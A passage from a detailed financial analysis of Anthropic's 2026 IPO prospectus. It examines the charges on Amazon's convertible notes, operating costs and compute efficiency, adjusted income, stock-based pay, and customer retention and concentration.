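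Conversion reduces other shareholders' stakes. If all the rollover notes converted and nothing else changed, outstanding shares would rise from 13.2 billion to 14.8 billion and Amazon's stake would rise to 23.6%. Someone who owned 1% of Anthropic beforehand would own just under 0.9%. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock about this effect, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

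### Charges after the IPO

A further charge is likely in the fourth quarter. The shares ended trading at $88.91 on 20 November, the day the offering closed (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), which is $18 above the value per share that Anthropic had used at the end of September.

The table shows the estimated charge at several possible share prices on 31 December. The estimates assume that the first group of notes converted at $83, which adds $3.5 billion to the charge in every case, and that each rollover note is worth as much as the shares it converts into. Other financial instruments could increase or reduce these amounts.

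| Share price on 31 December | Fourth-quarter effect on net income |
| --- | --- |
| $65.00 | $5.6 billion gain |
| $75.00 | $9.9 billion charge |
| $83.00 | $22.3 billion charge |
| $88.91 | $31.4 billion charge |

Anthropic would avoid a charge on the notes only if the shares ended the year below about $69, roughly 23% under their price on 20 November.

The fourth-quarter charge probably won't be the last. Every $1 change in the share price changes the value of the rollover notes by about $1.55 billion. A 37-cent rise over a quarter would reduce Anthropic's net income by as much as the operating loss did in the third quarter of 2026. These swings will shrink only as the notes convert, but they should be easier to check because a market price will replace most of the company's own estimate.

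Interest under an agreement with Broadcom could also widen the gap between operating and net results. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The interest rate is normally 9%, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. If Anthropic used the full amount, interest would be about $3.8 billion in the first year. Unlike the charges on Amazon's notes, this interest would not reverse if the share price fell.

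### The gains at Amazon and Alphabet

Amazon gained $62.9 billion on its stakes in private companies, chiefly Anthropic, between January and September 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In July, Cape Fear Advisors treated Amazon's $12.3 billion first-quarter gain as the counterpart of a loss at Anthropic, arguing that "the investor's gain is the issuer's charge."

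The principle holds for the notes, but the $12.3 billion came mainly from Amazon's preferred stock. Anthropic's fair-value charge does not include preferred stock, so a rise in its price produces a gain for Amazon and no equivalent loss for Anthropic. Amazon revalues this stock only when it sees a new price for similar shares. The May funding round provided one, and Amazon wrote up its preferred stock by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, according to the quarterly report quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

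Amazon's net income excludes the gain that does match Anthropic's charge. Amazon revalues the notes every quarter and records the increase in other comprehensive income, a category for certain gains and losses that companies leave out of profit. Early in 2026, Amazon disclosed that the notes were worth $45.8 billion, according to Briefly's *Amazon's $8 billion Anthropic investment balloons to $61 billion*. If that was their value at the end of 2025, they gained about $100 billion by the end of September. Anthropic's fair-value charge for the same nine months was $94.3 billion. The companies use different estimates, so an exact match would be surprising.

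The two companies' accounts can differ widely. In the third quarter, Anthropic recorded a $21.9 billion fair-value charge, while Amazon adjusted the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by only $39 million. Amazon (2026) attributed a small fall in its net income that quarter mainly to not repeating the $9.5 billion gain it had recorded on Anthropic a year earlier.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, recorded an unrealized gain of about $77 billion in the second quarter on private investments it still held, which helped raise its net income to $112.1 billion. Its holdings in private companies were worth $124.3 billion at the end of June. Alphabet doesn't name Anthropic in the filing, but a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic was the main source of that value, according to 金融界. Anthropic's exact share of the value is unknown.

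Amazon's gains for the nine months and Alphabet's gain for the second quarter alone total about $140 billion, more than Anthropic's nine-month net loss. The gains can exceed the loss because most of them came from stock, which Anthropic does not revalue through its income statement.

### Is the loss meaningless, or a transfer to Amazon?

Mowshowitz dismisses the first-half loss as an effect of the rising share price. He points out that operations brought in cash during those six months and describes the notes as "already de facto converted." This is a sensible judgment about ownership, because no lender would normally turn down an $83 share for which it had paid about $3.37. But the final prospectus, published three weeks after his article, showed that most of the notes would remain debt, so they will keep affecting Anthropic's results even if Amazon is certain to convert them eventually.

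If the lender in the invented example had bought ten shares for $100 at the start instead of making a loan, the company would have ended with the same $100 of cash, the same 100 shares and the same owners, but it would never have reported a $400 loss. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two largest outside investors, both made enormous gains, but Google's gains stopped adding to Anthropic's losses once it held stock instead of notes. The loss depends so much on the form of the contract that it is a poor measure of how the business performed.

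The loss can also be read the opposite way, as a transfer of value from other shareholders to Amazon. Anthropic received $6.2 billion for notes that converted into shares worth $152.8 billion at the offering price of $83. If it had been able to sell those shares at that price, it would have raised $146.6 billion more, and every shareholder would have benefited.

Anthropic could not have sold shares at that price when it needed the money. Its revenue was still tiny in 2023 and 2024, and Amazon risked the company failing. If the conversion prices were fair at the time, the other owners gave up nothing when Anthropic and Amazon signed. They later shared the gains with Amazon, which had paid for its part. The other owners also became much richer in 2026, but the income statement doesn't include their gains.

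Existing shareholders still lose something, because they will own a smaller portion of a more valuable company. The charge measures how much Amazon's portion gained in value in a given period. It indicates that Amazon has a large claim on shares not yet issued, but it is much less useful as a measure of harm to anyone else.

People who bought shares in the offering did not pay for Amazon's earlier gains if they accounted for the rollover notes when valuing the shares. The simplest way is to add the 1.55 billion future shares to the number outstanding before calculating the value per share. An investor who does this should not also subtract the $128.5 billion debt, because that would count Amazon's claim twice.

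## Operating costs and the return to an operating loss in the third quarter

Anthropic came close to breaking even in the first half of 2026, excluding the charges on its notes and other financial items. It spent $1.04 on operations for every dollar of revenue, compared with about $2.80 a year earlier. It made an operating profit in the second quarter but returned to an operating loss in the third.

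### First-half expenses by type

Compute accounted for more than half of the $17.0 billion of operating expenses in the first half. The last line in the table is the total minus the other three lines.

| Expense, first half of 2026 | $ billion | Cents per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute and infrastructure | 8.95 | 55 |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | 3.17 | 19 |
| Personnel | 3.15 | 19 |
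| Everything else | 1.71 | 11 |
| Total | 16.98 | 104 |

Compute and infrastructure cost $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The expense nearly quadrupled in a year, while revenue rose fourteenfold.

Anthropic has few employees for its revenue. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) puts annual revenue per employee at more than $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. At that level, even very high pay is a modest share of revenue.

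The sales line probably includes the share of customers' payments that Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep, since Anthropic counts the full payments as revenue and the word "partnerships" is consistent with this. According to Lorica, the three marketplaces accounted for 48% of first-half revenue, or about $7.8 billion. If the line's entire $3.17 billion had gone to them, they would have kept 41% of what their customers paid. Their actual share must be well below that, because the line also covers Anthropic's own marketing.

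### Serving customers and developing models

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) divides first-half spending differently. It reports $2.4 billion for the cost of revenue (the cost of providing the service to customers) and $9.7 billion for research and development. It describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs, but that is more than Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense of $8.95 billion.

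The two sets of figures probably divide the same spending in different ways. One groups it by what the company buys, such as compute and personnel, and the other by what the purchase is for, such as cost of revenue and research. A researcher's salary would be a personnel expense in the first and a research expense in the second. If this is right, the $9.7 billion includes researchers' pay as well as the chips they use, and Kahn is wrong to describe it as purely computing costs.

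Compute and personnel together also come to $12.1 billion, but the two totals probably don't cover exactly the same costs. Some of Anthropic's staff must work in sales, law or finance rather than running the service or doing research. The research figure therefore probably includes other costs too, such as data bought for training, though the exact overlap is uncertain.

If the $2.4 billion cost of revenue were all compute, serving paying customers would have taken about 27% of the compute bill. The other $6.5 billion would have gone to training, experiments and uses that bring in no revenue, such as free accounts. If part of the $2.4 billion paid for something else, paying customers' share of the compute bill was smaller.

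Serving customers has become much cheaper relative to sales. The cost of revenue rose 135% in a year, which implies it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, or 88 cents per dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 it was 15 cents per dollar, which leaves a gross margin of 85%. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives the same figure.

An 85% margin contradicts the claim that Anthropic sells its service for less than it costs to run. That margin doesn't account for the cost of developing models, and it probably doesn't account for the marketplaces' share either. Subtracting all sales, marketing and partnerships expenses as well would lower the margin to 66%, so the margin after paying resellers is between 66% and 85%.

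Research cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue, so Anthropic could report a very large profit for a while if it stopped doing research. Lorica doubts that the profit would last. Models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, so customers clearly move to new models quickly. Anthropic has to keep paying to develop new ones, much as a retailer has to keep buying stock. The operating result, which includes the cost of training, is therefore a better test of the business than the gross margin.

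### Operating results by quarter

First-quarter figures in the table are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures. Second-quarter compute is revenue divided by 2.08, Anthropic's reported ratio of revenue to compute. The third-quarter amounts for compute and donations are from Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). Other operating expenses include any donations in the first half. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and small differences are due to rounding.

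| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.90 |
| Matching of employee donations | – | – | 1.96 |
| Other operating expenses | 3.01 | 5.03 | 5.66 |
| Operating result | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Operating result as a share of revenue | −35% | 8% | −3% |

Anthropic made its first profit in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Revenue rose by $6.8 billion from the previous quarter, while operating expenses rose by only $4.2 billion.

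In the third quarter, operating expenses grew more than revenue, reversing the earlier pattern. Expenses rose by $6.9 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion. Compute accounted for $4.3 billion of the increase in expenses, donations for $2.0 billion and everything else for $0.6 billion.

Total expenses grew 66% in the third quarter, about the same rate as in the second quarter (65%). Revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter but grew only 47% in the third, so Anthropic returned to an operating loss.

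Nolan attributes the loss to a surge in computing costs. Rijo reported that Anthropic's amended prospectus named two main causes, $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.2% of revenue, close to the second quarter's 8.4%. Expenses other than the donation charge rose 47%, the same rate as revenue.

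Under the program, Anthropic adds its own contribution when employees give to charity. The charge used no cash, so the company presumably gives shares or promises to give them. At $70.91 per share, the value Anthropic used for Amazon's notes at the end of September, the $1.96 billion charge equals about 28 million shares, or 0.2% of the company, so the cost to other shareholders is small. The charge may recur, since a listing makes it easier for employees to value and give away their shares.

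### Why short-term compute costs more

Deutscher reports that Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand for hardware exceeded expectations, the company had to buy more capacity at short notice, at a premium. A supplier with free capacity can charge a high price in a tight market, and it also has to find another customer when a short contract ends.

The long lead time helps explain the shortage. On that schedule, Anthropic would have ordered its capacity for the summer of 2026 between January and September 2025, when its revenue was between $0.4 billion and $1.4 billion a quarter. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 to 45 times as high. Few planners would have ordered enough for such growth, and a company that did would have had to pay for idle chips if the growth hadn't come.

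The $5.0 billion is the full price of the short-term compute, though Deutscher calls it a charge, which may suggest a one-time penalty. Anthropic would have had to pay most or much of that amount for the same capacity under longer contracts, so only the premium is an extra cost. Anthropic has stated that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more", which could mean a wide range of percentages.

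The table estimates how the third quarter would have looked if Anthropic had bought the same capacity at multi-year prices. The premiums are assumptions.

| Assumed premium | Amount saved ($ billion) | Operating result ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | −0.57 | $1.71 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.43 | $1.91 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.10 | $2.06 |
| 100% | 2.50 | 1.93 | $2.29 |

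A 13% premium would explain the whole operating loss. "Significantly more" almost certainly means more than 13%, so Anthropic would probably have made a profit if it had avoided either the premium or the donation charge.

Anthropic was probably already buying short-term compute in the second quarter. Short-term compute made up about half of the $9.9 billion third-quarter compute bill, which leaves $4.9 billion for compute under longer contracts. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, so unless some long-term capacity expired or became cheaper, that total must have included several hundred million dollars of short-term purchases.

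Compute spending rose by $4.3 billion, and serving more customers can explain only part of that. In the first half, serving customers took 15 cents of compute per dollar of revenue. At that rate, $5.4 billion of additional sales would have required about $0.8 billion of additional spending. Lower prices and more demanding models may have raised the rate, but most of the additional spending probably went on research and training, or on the premium. If so, the third-quarter operating loss was partly the result of a choice to keep developing models while chips were expensive.

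Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes into use, according to Nolan. That should reduce the premium, but each quarter of delay means another quarter of paying the higher price.

### Compute efficiency by quarter

Anthropic defines compute efficiency as revenue divided by compute and infrastructure expense in the same period. A ratio of 2 means the company had $2 of revenue for each $1 it spent on compute and infrastructure, whether to serve customers or to train models.

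Anthropic earned $0.69 of revenue per dollar of compute in the fourth quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). In early 2025, it spent $2.51 on compute per dollar of revenue (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The ratios for the other quarters can be calculated from the half-year totals and Caijing's figure of 382% for the annual growth of compute expense in the third quarter.

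| Quarter | Compute expense ($ billion) | Compute efficiency | Extra compute per extra dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2025 | 0.94 | 0.40 | – |
| Q2 2025 | 1.39 | 0.57 | $1.09 |
| Q3 2025 | 2.05 | 0.67 | $1.12 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.96 | 0.69 | $1.37 |
| Q1 2026 | 3.39 | 1.40 | $0.16 |
| Q2 2026 | 5.56 | 2.08 | $0.32 |
| Q3 2026 | 9.90 | 1.71 | $0.80 |

Tully also writes that Anthropic collected 67 cents per dollar of infrastructure cost in the last quarter of 2025, which doesn't match his ratio of 0.69. He may have used the third quarter's figure by mistake, since that was 67 cents. The difference is too small to affect the trend.

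The last column divides the increase in compute expense from one quarter to the next by the increase in revenue. Compute expense rose by 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, compared with 32 cents between the first and second. Compute expense averaged 58 cents per dollar of total revenue in the third quarter, which is lower than 80 cents because it includes the business Anthropic already had.

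Anthropic also buys compute for training, so this does not mean that another $100 of sales costs $80 to serve. A large training run can fall in a quarter when sales grow slowly. In the first quarter of 2026, by contrast, revenue more than doubled while compute expense rose only 15%, probably because Anthropic made fuller use of capacity it was already paying for. The 16 cents was unlikely to last, and the 80 cents may also be unusual.

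The fall in the ratio from 2.08 to 1.71 has at least three possible causes. Price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million, but adding that back would raise the ratio only to 1.77. The premium on short-term compute could explain the rest, or even the entire fall if the premium was around 54%. A smaller premium would mean that Anthropic also used more compute for each dollar of sales, either for research or to serve customers. Using more to serve customers would worry investors most, because cheaper long-term contracts would then solve only part of the problem.

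Parekh, writing before the third-quarter results, took the ratios as confirmation that revenue was growing faster than compute expense. That was still true over a full year, with revenue up 1,127% and compute expense up 382%. Between the second and third quarters, however, compute expense rose 78% and revenue rose 47%.

A ratio above 1 isn't enough for a profit, because Anthropic has other expenses. In the first quarter of 2026 the ratio was 1.40, and the company still lost $1.67 billion. In the third quarter it needed a ratio of about 1.82 to break even after the donation charge, or about 1.50 without it. The actual ratio was 1.71, so Anthropic would have made a profit without the charge. The break-even ratio had been about 1.77 in the second quarter, and the drop to 1.50 excluding the charge shows how slowly other expenses had grown.

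Anthropic could also easily improve the ratio in ways that would harm the company. If it halved its training budget, compute efficiency would rise immediately, but sales would suffer only later, when competitors released better models.

### How Anthropic calculates adjusted operating income

Caijing reports adjusted operating income, which leaves out stock-based pay and non-cash donations, of $2,235 million in the second quarter and $2,463 million in the third. Tully puts the first-half total at $1.62 billion. The first-quarter figure and the costs added back are calculated by subtraction, in millions of dollars.

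| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | First half | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating result | −1,667 | 974 | −693 | −567 |
| Costs added back | 1,052 | 1,261 | 2,313 | 3,030 |
| Adjusted operating income | −615 | 2,235 | 1,620 | 2,463 |
| Share of revenue | −13% | 19% | 10% | 15% |

According to Parekh, the first-half margin was −159% a year earlier. Nearly all of the improvement since then comes from revenue growing faster than expenses, and little of it comes from the choice of measure.

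Adjusted profit rose by $228 million in the third quarter, while the operating result fell by more than $1.5 billion. The donation charge is the main reason for the difference. The adjusted margin still fell by almost five percentage points. It includes the full cost of short-term compute, because Anthropic does not add any of it back.

Compute costs alone would have lowered the margin by about ten points, but Anthropic offset roughly half of this by cutting its other adjusted expenses from 33 to 27 cents per dollar of revenue. Salaries and office costs don't have to rise in step with sales, so this is a good sign for the business if compute prices come down.

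An earlier Bloomberg report, cited by Mowshowitz, put the third-quarter adjusted margin at 11%. On $16.8 billion of revenue, that would be about $1.85 billion, some $0.6 billion less than the amount in Anthropic's filing. The leaked figure may have been preliminary, or it may have included a cost that Anthropic later left out.

### Should stock-based pay count?

Anthropic's stock-based pay for the third quarter was about $1.07 billion, if matched donations were the only charitable contributions it added back. That is around $200,000 for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. In the first half, stock-based pay could have made up as much as 73% of the personnel expense, although the costs added back probably also included some donations.

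One argument for excluding stock compensation is that it uses no cash, so a lender who wants to know whether Anthropic can pay its bills has good reason to ignore it. Another is that the expense depends on the share value when the company makes each award, and Anthropic's shares more than doubled in value in a single quarter. Two employees doing the same job can therefore produce very different expenses, depending on when they joined.

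Investors have another argument, similar to the one about Amazon's notes. If they value Anthropic per share and include all the shares it has promised to employees, also deducting the cost of those awards from profit would count them twice.

That argument works for past awards but not for future ones. Anthropic will have to keep paying its staff, and no share count includes the shares it has yet to promise. If Anthropic sold $1.07 billion of new shares to investors each quarter and paid employees the proceeds in cash instead of granting them stock, it would have the same amount of cash and about the same number of shares outstanding. Its adjusted operating income would be $1.07 billion lower, with no change in the business.

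The recorded expense may also understate what employees receive. When investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion, a share was worth about $23, based on the current number of shares. Anthropic used a value of $70.91 at the end of September. For an award made at the lower value, Anthropic still records the original cost as the employee earns it. Other shareholders therefore gave up much more value than the recorded expense, though they also gained from the rise in the share price.

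Stock-based pay should therefore count when judging whether the business covers its costs. The donation charge is easier to exclude, because Anthropic doesn't need to make gifts to sell its models. But some employees may have joined or stayed partly because of the matching program, so the charge isn't entirely separate from pay.

### Is Anthropic already profitable?

Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half, even with its net loss set aside. Mowshowitz, who set aside the net loss and cited positive cash flow, concluded in October that the company was profitable. Positive cash flow does not cancel the operating loss, because pay in shares is a cost even though it uses no cash.

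Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion, or 4% of revenue, in the nine months to September. Without the third quarter's donation charge, it would have had an operating profit of $0.70 billion, or 2% of revenue. Excluding stock-based pay as well gives adjusted operating income of $4.08 billion, or 12% of revenue.

The second of these is the fairest measure of the underlying business, and by that measure Anthropic is slightly above break-even for the year so far. On the same basis, it made a profit of about 8% of revenue in both the second and third quarters, after training costs and stock-based pay. In early 2025, it was spending almost three times its revenue.

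Anthropic records most of the cost of developing a model before the model earns anything, so when it is growing fast, its current revenue is set against the larger cost of future models. Defenders could argue that even 8% is therefore too low, since matching each model's cost to its own sales would show a higher profit. The argument about timing is reasonable, but it assumes that the next models will sell well enough to repay their cost. If revenue stopped growing, the extra profit from matching would disappear, and Anthropic would still have to pay for the following generation of models.

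Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made a profit of $1.4 billion in the third quarter. An 8% fall in average prices, with no change in usage or costs, would also have erased that profit.

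## What the customer figures say about whether revenue will last

The prospectus gives impressive figures on how fast customers have increased their spending, but much weaker figures on how much they must keep spending.

### Large and small customers

More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 of revenue in the twelve months to 30 September 2026. Franzen reports that more than 1,900 of them reached $1 million and about 250 reached $10 million. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended filing, puts revenue from all these customers at $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's total. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

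| Revenue from each customer over twelve months | Customers | Combined revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 or more | 11,900 | $26.1 billion |
| of which $1 million or more | 1,900 | at least $16 billion |
| of which $10 million or more | 250 | at least $10 billion |
| Less than $100,000 | about 40 million | $9.2 billion |

The two minimums follow from the other figures. About 10,000 customers fall between $100,000 and $1 million, so together they supplied at most $10 billion of the $26.1 billion. The minimum for the top 250 adds the revenue of the five largest customers, discussed below, to $10 million from each of the others. The smaller customers paid an average of about $230, close to the price of a year of Anthropic's $20-a-month Pro subscription.

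Futurum Group reported that Anthropic had 500 customers spending more than $1 million a year in February 2026 and more than 1,000 in April. Those counts scaled recent spending up to a full year, while the September count of 1,900 added up twelve months of actual revenue. The first method gives a higher count when spending is growing, so the rise to 1,900 understates the growth. But the September count would still include a customer who spent $2 million by May and then left.

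Most large companies could afford to spend far more on Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. In the third quarter, those payments made up less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses.

Whether customers will spend more depends largely on employees who don't write software. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each such user of Claude's enterprise plan. Lorica doubts that spending on these employees will grow as it has for programmers. When software becomes cheaper to write, companies may write more of it, but an insurer that processes claims faster doesn't get more claims. Anthropic reports, however, that Cowork, its tool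 for office work, gained users faster than Claude Code had at the same point after launch. That is evidence of interest in the product, but it doesn't show that companies will spend as much on office workers as on programmers.

### Net revenue retention of 900%

Net revenue retention is the amount a company's customers from a year earlier spend now, as a percentage of what they spent then. It excludes newer customers. At 100%, increases by some customers offset cuts and departures by others. Anthropic's figure was about 900%, so the customers it had a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much in total.

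The example below uses invented numbers for a supplier with three customers in the first year and a fourth who joined later.

| Customer | Spending a year ago | Spending now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, which had just begun a trial | $2,000 | $150,000 |
| B, already a regular user | $16,000 | $30,000 |
| C, which has left | $2,000 | $0 |
| Total for the group | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| D, a new customer | – | $50,000 |

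Retention is $180,000 divided by $20,000, or 900%. Customer A accounts for almost all of it because its trial was so small. Without A, retention would be 167%. The 900% figure also doesn't show that the supplier lost one of its three original customers.

Many of Anthropic's customers were probably in A's position. Lorica attributes the high figure to customers who started small and expanded, and the product dates support this. In September 2025, Claude Code had been available for about seven months, and Cowork did not yet exist.

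GAAP does not define net revenue retention, so companies choose which customers to include and which periods to compare. Caijing and Sacra both report Anthropic's figure without its method, which could greatly affect the result. If a customer began spending $10,000 a month on 1 September 2025 and never changed that amount, comparing the twelve months through September 2026 with the previous twelve would give retention of 1,200% ($120,000 against $10,000). Comparing the third quarter of 2026 with the third quarter of 2025 would give 300%.

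Even so, late starts alone can't explain Anthropic's growth. If the 900% covers all customers and compares third quarters, existing customers increased their spending from $1.4 billion to about $12.4 billion, which was 73% of third-quarter revenue. New customers supplied the other $4.5 billion. If the 900% compares twelve-month totals instead, existing customers' share is 70%. Either way, most of the growth came from customers Anthropic already had, which is better evidence of satisfaction than growth from new customers trying the product.

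In June, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) estimated a much lower retention rate of 140%, with an upper bound of 170% until Anthropic published figures for groups of customers. At 140% retention, existing customers would have supplied only $1.9 billion in revenue in the third quarter.

Retention will almost certainly fall sharply over the next year, however well the business does. Customers who spent $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would have to spend $153 billion a year later to repeat 900% retention. At 150%, they would spend $25.4 billion, an increase of $8.5 billion, which would be a good result for a company of this size despite the much lower percentage.

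The figure also covers very little of Anthropic's present business. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was 8% of revenue in the same quarter of 2026, so most current spending is too recent to show whether customers will maintain it for a year. The 2027 figure will be a much better test of that.

### Usage fees and short notice

Usage fees brought in about $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or 80% of revenue, according to Kahn. Sacra gives $26.3 billion, or 79%, for the first nine months, so the share barely changed in the third quarter.

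Anthropic warns in the S-1 that much of its revenue is not covered by long-term customer commitments, and that contracts let customers reduce usage or leave with little or no notice. Its payments to suppliers are much harder to reduce. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, published before the public filing, an analyst described the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual."

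Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, shifted much of its spending on models from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Sacra also writes that companies often use both suppliers and move work between them as new models come out. These companies have already connected their software to OpenAI, so moving more work there should be fairly easy.

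High costs may also lead customers to spend less. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described "sticker shock" among US companies. It cited the consulting firm Bain, which surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that the expected value of AI "didn't arrive." Anthropic's revenue still rose by $5.4 billion in the quarter after that article, so any backlash was too weak to stop its growth.

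The third quarter was also a mild test of customer loyalty. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had a weak period relative to competitors', and few contracts kept customers from leaving. Still, the run-rate appears to have risen slightly between July and September. Customers didn't leave in large numbers, though a few months may be too short for a big company to test and adopt an alternative.

### Revenue under contract

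Remaining performance obligations are contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned. Anthropic's total combines payments received in advance with other amounts that customers can't cancel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). If a customer commits to spend $10 million over two years and has used $3 million, the remaining obligation is $7 million, even if the customer is on course to spend $40 million.

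| | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remaining performance obligations | $10.8 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Revenue for the quarter just ended | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Obligations as a share of that revenue | 93% | 81% |
| Days of revenue covered | 85 | 75 |

For comparison, a company that sold only one-year contracts, with start dates spread evenly over the year, would have an average of six months left on each, so its obligations would equal about two quarters' revenue. Anthropic's obligations equal less than one quarter's revenue, and some of them may come from contracts that run for several years.

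Even if Anthropic had earned the entire June balance by the end of September, at least $6.2 billion of third-quarter revenue, or 36%, would have come from spending that no customer had committed to when the quarter began. The real share was probably much higher. It is an encouraging sign of demand that customers spent this money without a commitment, but they were also free to spend less.

The total is therefore a minimum and a poor forecast. It would be most useful in a downturn, when customers might spend only what their contracts required. The contracts in place at the end of September would then bring in less than one quarter of recent revenue.

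### The largest customers

The five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue, or $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that two customers each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025. No customer exceeded 10% in 2026. Three cloud marketplaces handled nearly half of Anthropic's sales, so the company must be counting the final buyer as the customer in these figures.

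The top five customers' share of revenue also seems to have fallen during 2026, from about 29% in the first half to 21% ($3.6 billion) in the third quarter. The third-quarter share follows from Sacra's report that customers outside the top five generated 79% of revenue. The first-half share comes from subtracting the $3.6 billion from the top five's nine-month total, which assumes that the same five companies led in both periods. Rounding could move the 29% by a point or two.

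The largest customers spent much more in the third quarter than their first-half average of $2.4 billion a quarter. Their share of revenue fell because the rest of the business grew faster.

Anthropic's top five customers still provided an average of about $700 million each in revenue in the third quarter. Losing one that size would have cut revenue by 4%. Before any savings on compute, it would also have cut about half of the $1.4 billion operating profit Anthropic would have made without the donation charge. Anthropic expects to keep depending on a limited number of customers and warns in the filing that some could account for a larger share of revenue.

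### New models and falling prices

More than 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models at most about six months old, but this doesn't measure how willing customers are to leave Anthropic. A business can usually move to Anthropic's next model under the same contract and with few changes to its software. Some have to move because Anthropic retires older models.

The pace does leave Anthropic little time to earn back the cost of each model. It also means a poor generation of models could hurt revenue within a quarter or two, because few customers would want to stay on the previous one while competitors improved.

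New models have also reduced what customers pay for the same work. The $600 million of price reductions and discounts that Nolan reported for the third quarter offset about 10% of the revenue added by higher usage and new subscriptions.

The $600 million amounts to an average price cut of 3.4% in one quarter. Three consecutive cuts of that size would lower prices by about 10%, more than the 8% that would have erased the third quarter's profit before the donation charge. Cheaper computing or more usage could offset such cuts, as more usage did in the third quarter.

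Opus 5.5 raises the amount of extra usage Anthropic needs to maintain its revenue. It cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to the filing as quoted by Rijo. A customer who spent $100 on 100 tasks would now pay $60 for them and would need to run 167 tasks to spend $100 again. Anthropic's revenue run-rate rose by about 14% in October, which is a good early sign, but that figure covers all its products, so it doesn't show how Opus users responded.

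### Customers who broke the rules

An estimated 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue comes from rule-breaking customers. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of that revenue to distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers.

If Anthropic enforces its rules fully, it will lose this revenue. If the share was the same in every quarter, these customers paid between $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion in the third quarter. That is far less than the $5.4 billion of revenue Anthropic added that quarter, but losing all of it would have eliminated more than half of the profit Anthropic would have made without the donation charge.

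Keeping these customers could cost Anthropic more in the long run, because a customer who uses Claude to train a cheaper competitor pays Anthropic once and may later take other customers away. The estimate could also be too low, because Nolan describes these as customers Anthropic later found to be breaking its policies, and it may not have found them all.

### Multi-year contracts with minimum spending

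Anthropic has responded to the lack of commitment by offering business customers lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, Kahn reports. These contracts set a minimum spend.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a customer that spends $10 million a year on usage signs a two-year contract with a 10% discount and a minimum of $8 million a year. If its usage stays the same, it pays $9 million a year, so Anthropic receives $1 million less than it would without the contract. If its usage halves, it pays the $8 million minimum instead of the $5 million it would pay without the contract. The contract also adds $16 million to Anthropic's remaining performance obligations at signing.

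The policy had produced some results by September. Obligations rose by $3.0 billion during the third quarter, and new commitments must have been larger than that, because Anthropic also recognized part of the June balance as revenue. But revenue grew faster than obligations, so contracts covered a smaller share of the business by the end of the quarter. Contractual discounts also contributed to the $600 million decrease in revenue.

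Customers have reasons to refuse long contracts with minimum spending. Axios found businesses reluctant to commit to one AI supplier for several years, and McEachran treats the prospectus as a warning to companies about depending on a single vendor. The best model may come from a different company next year. Falling prices are a smaller obstacle if the minimum is a sum of money, since the customer gets more work for the same payment, but the customer then has to find enough work to use up the minimum.

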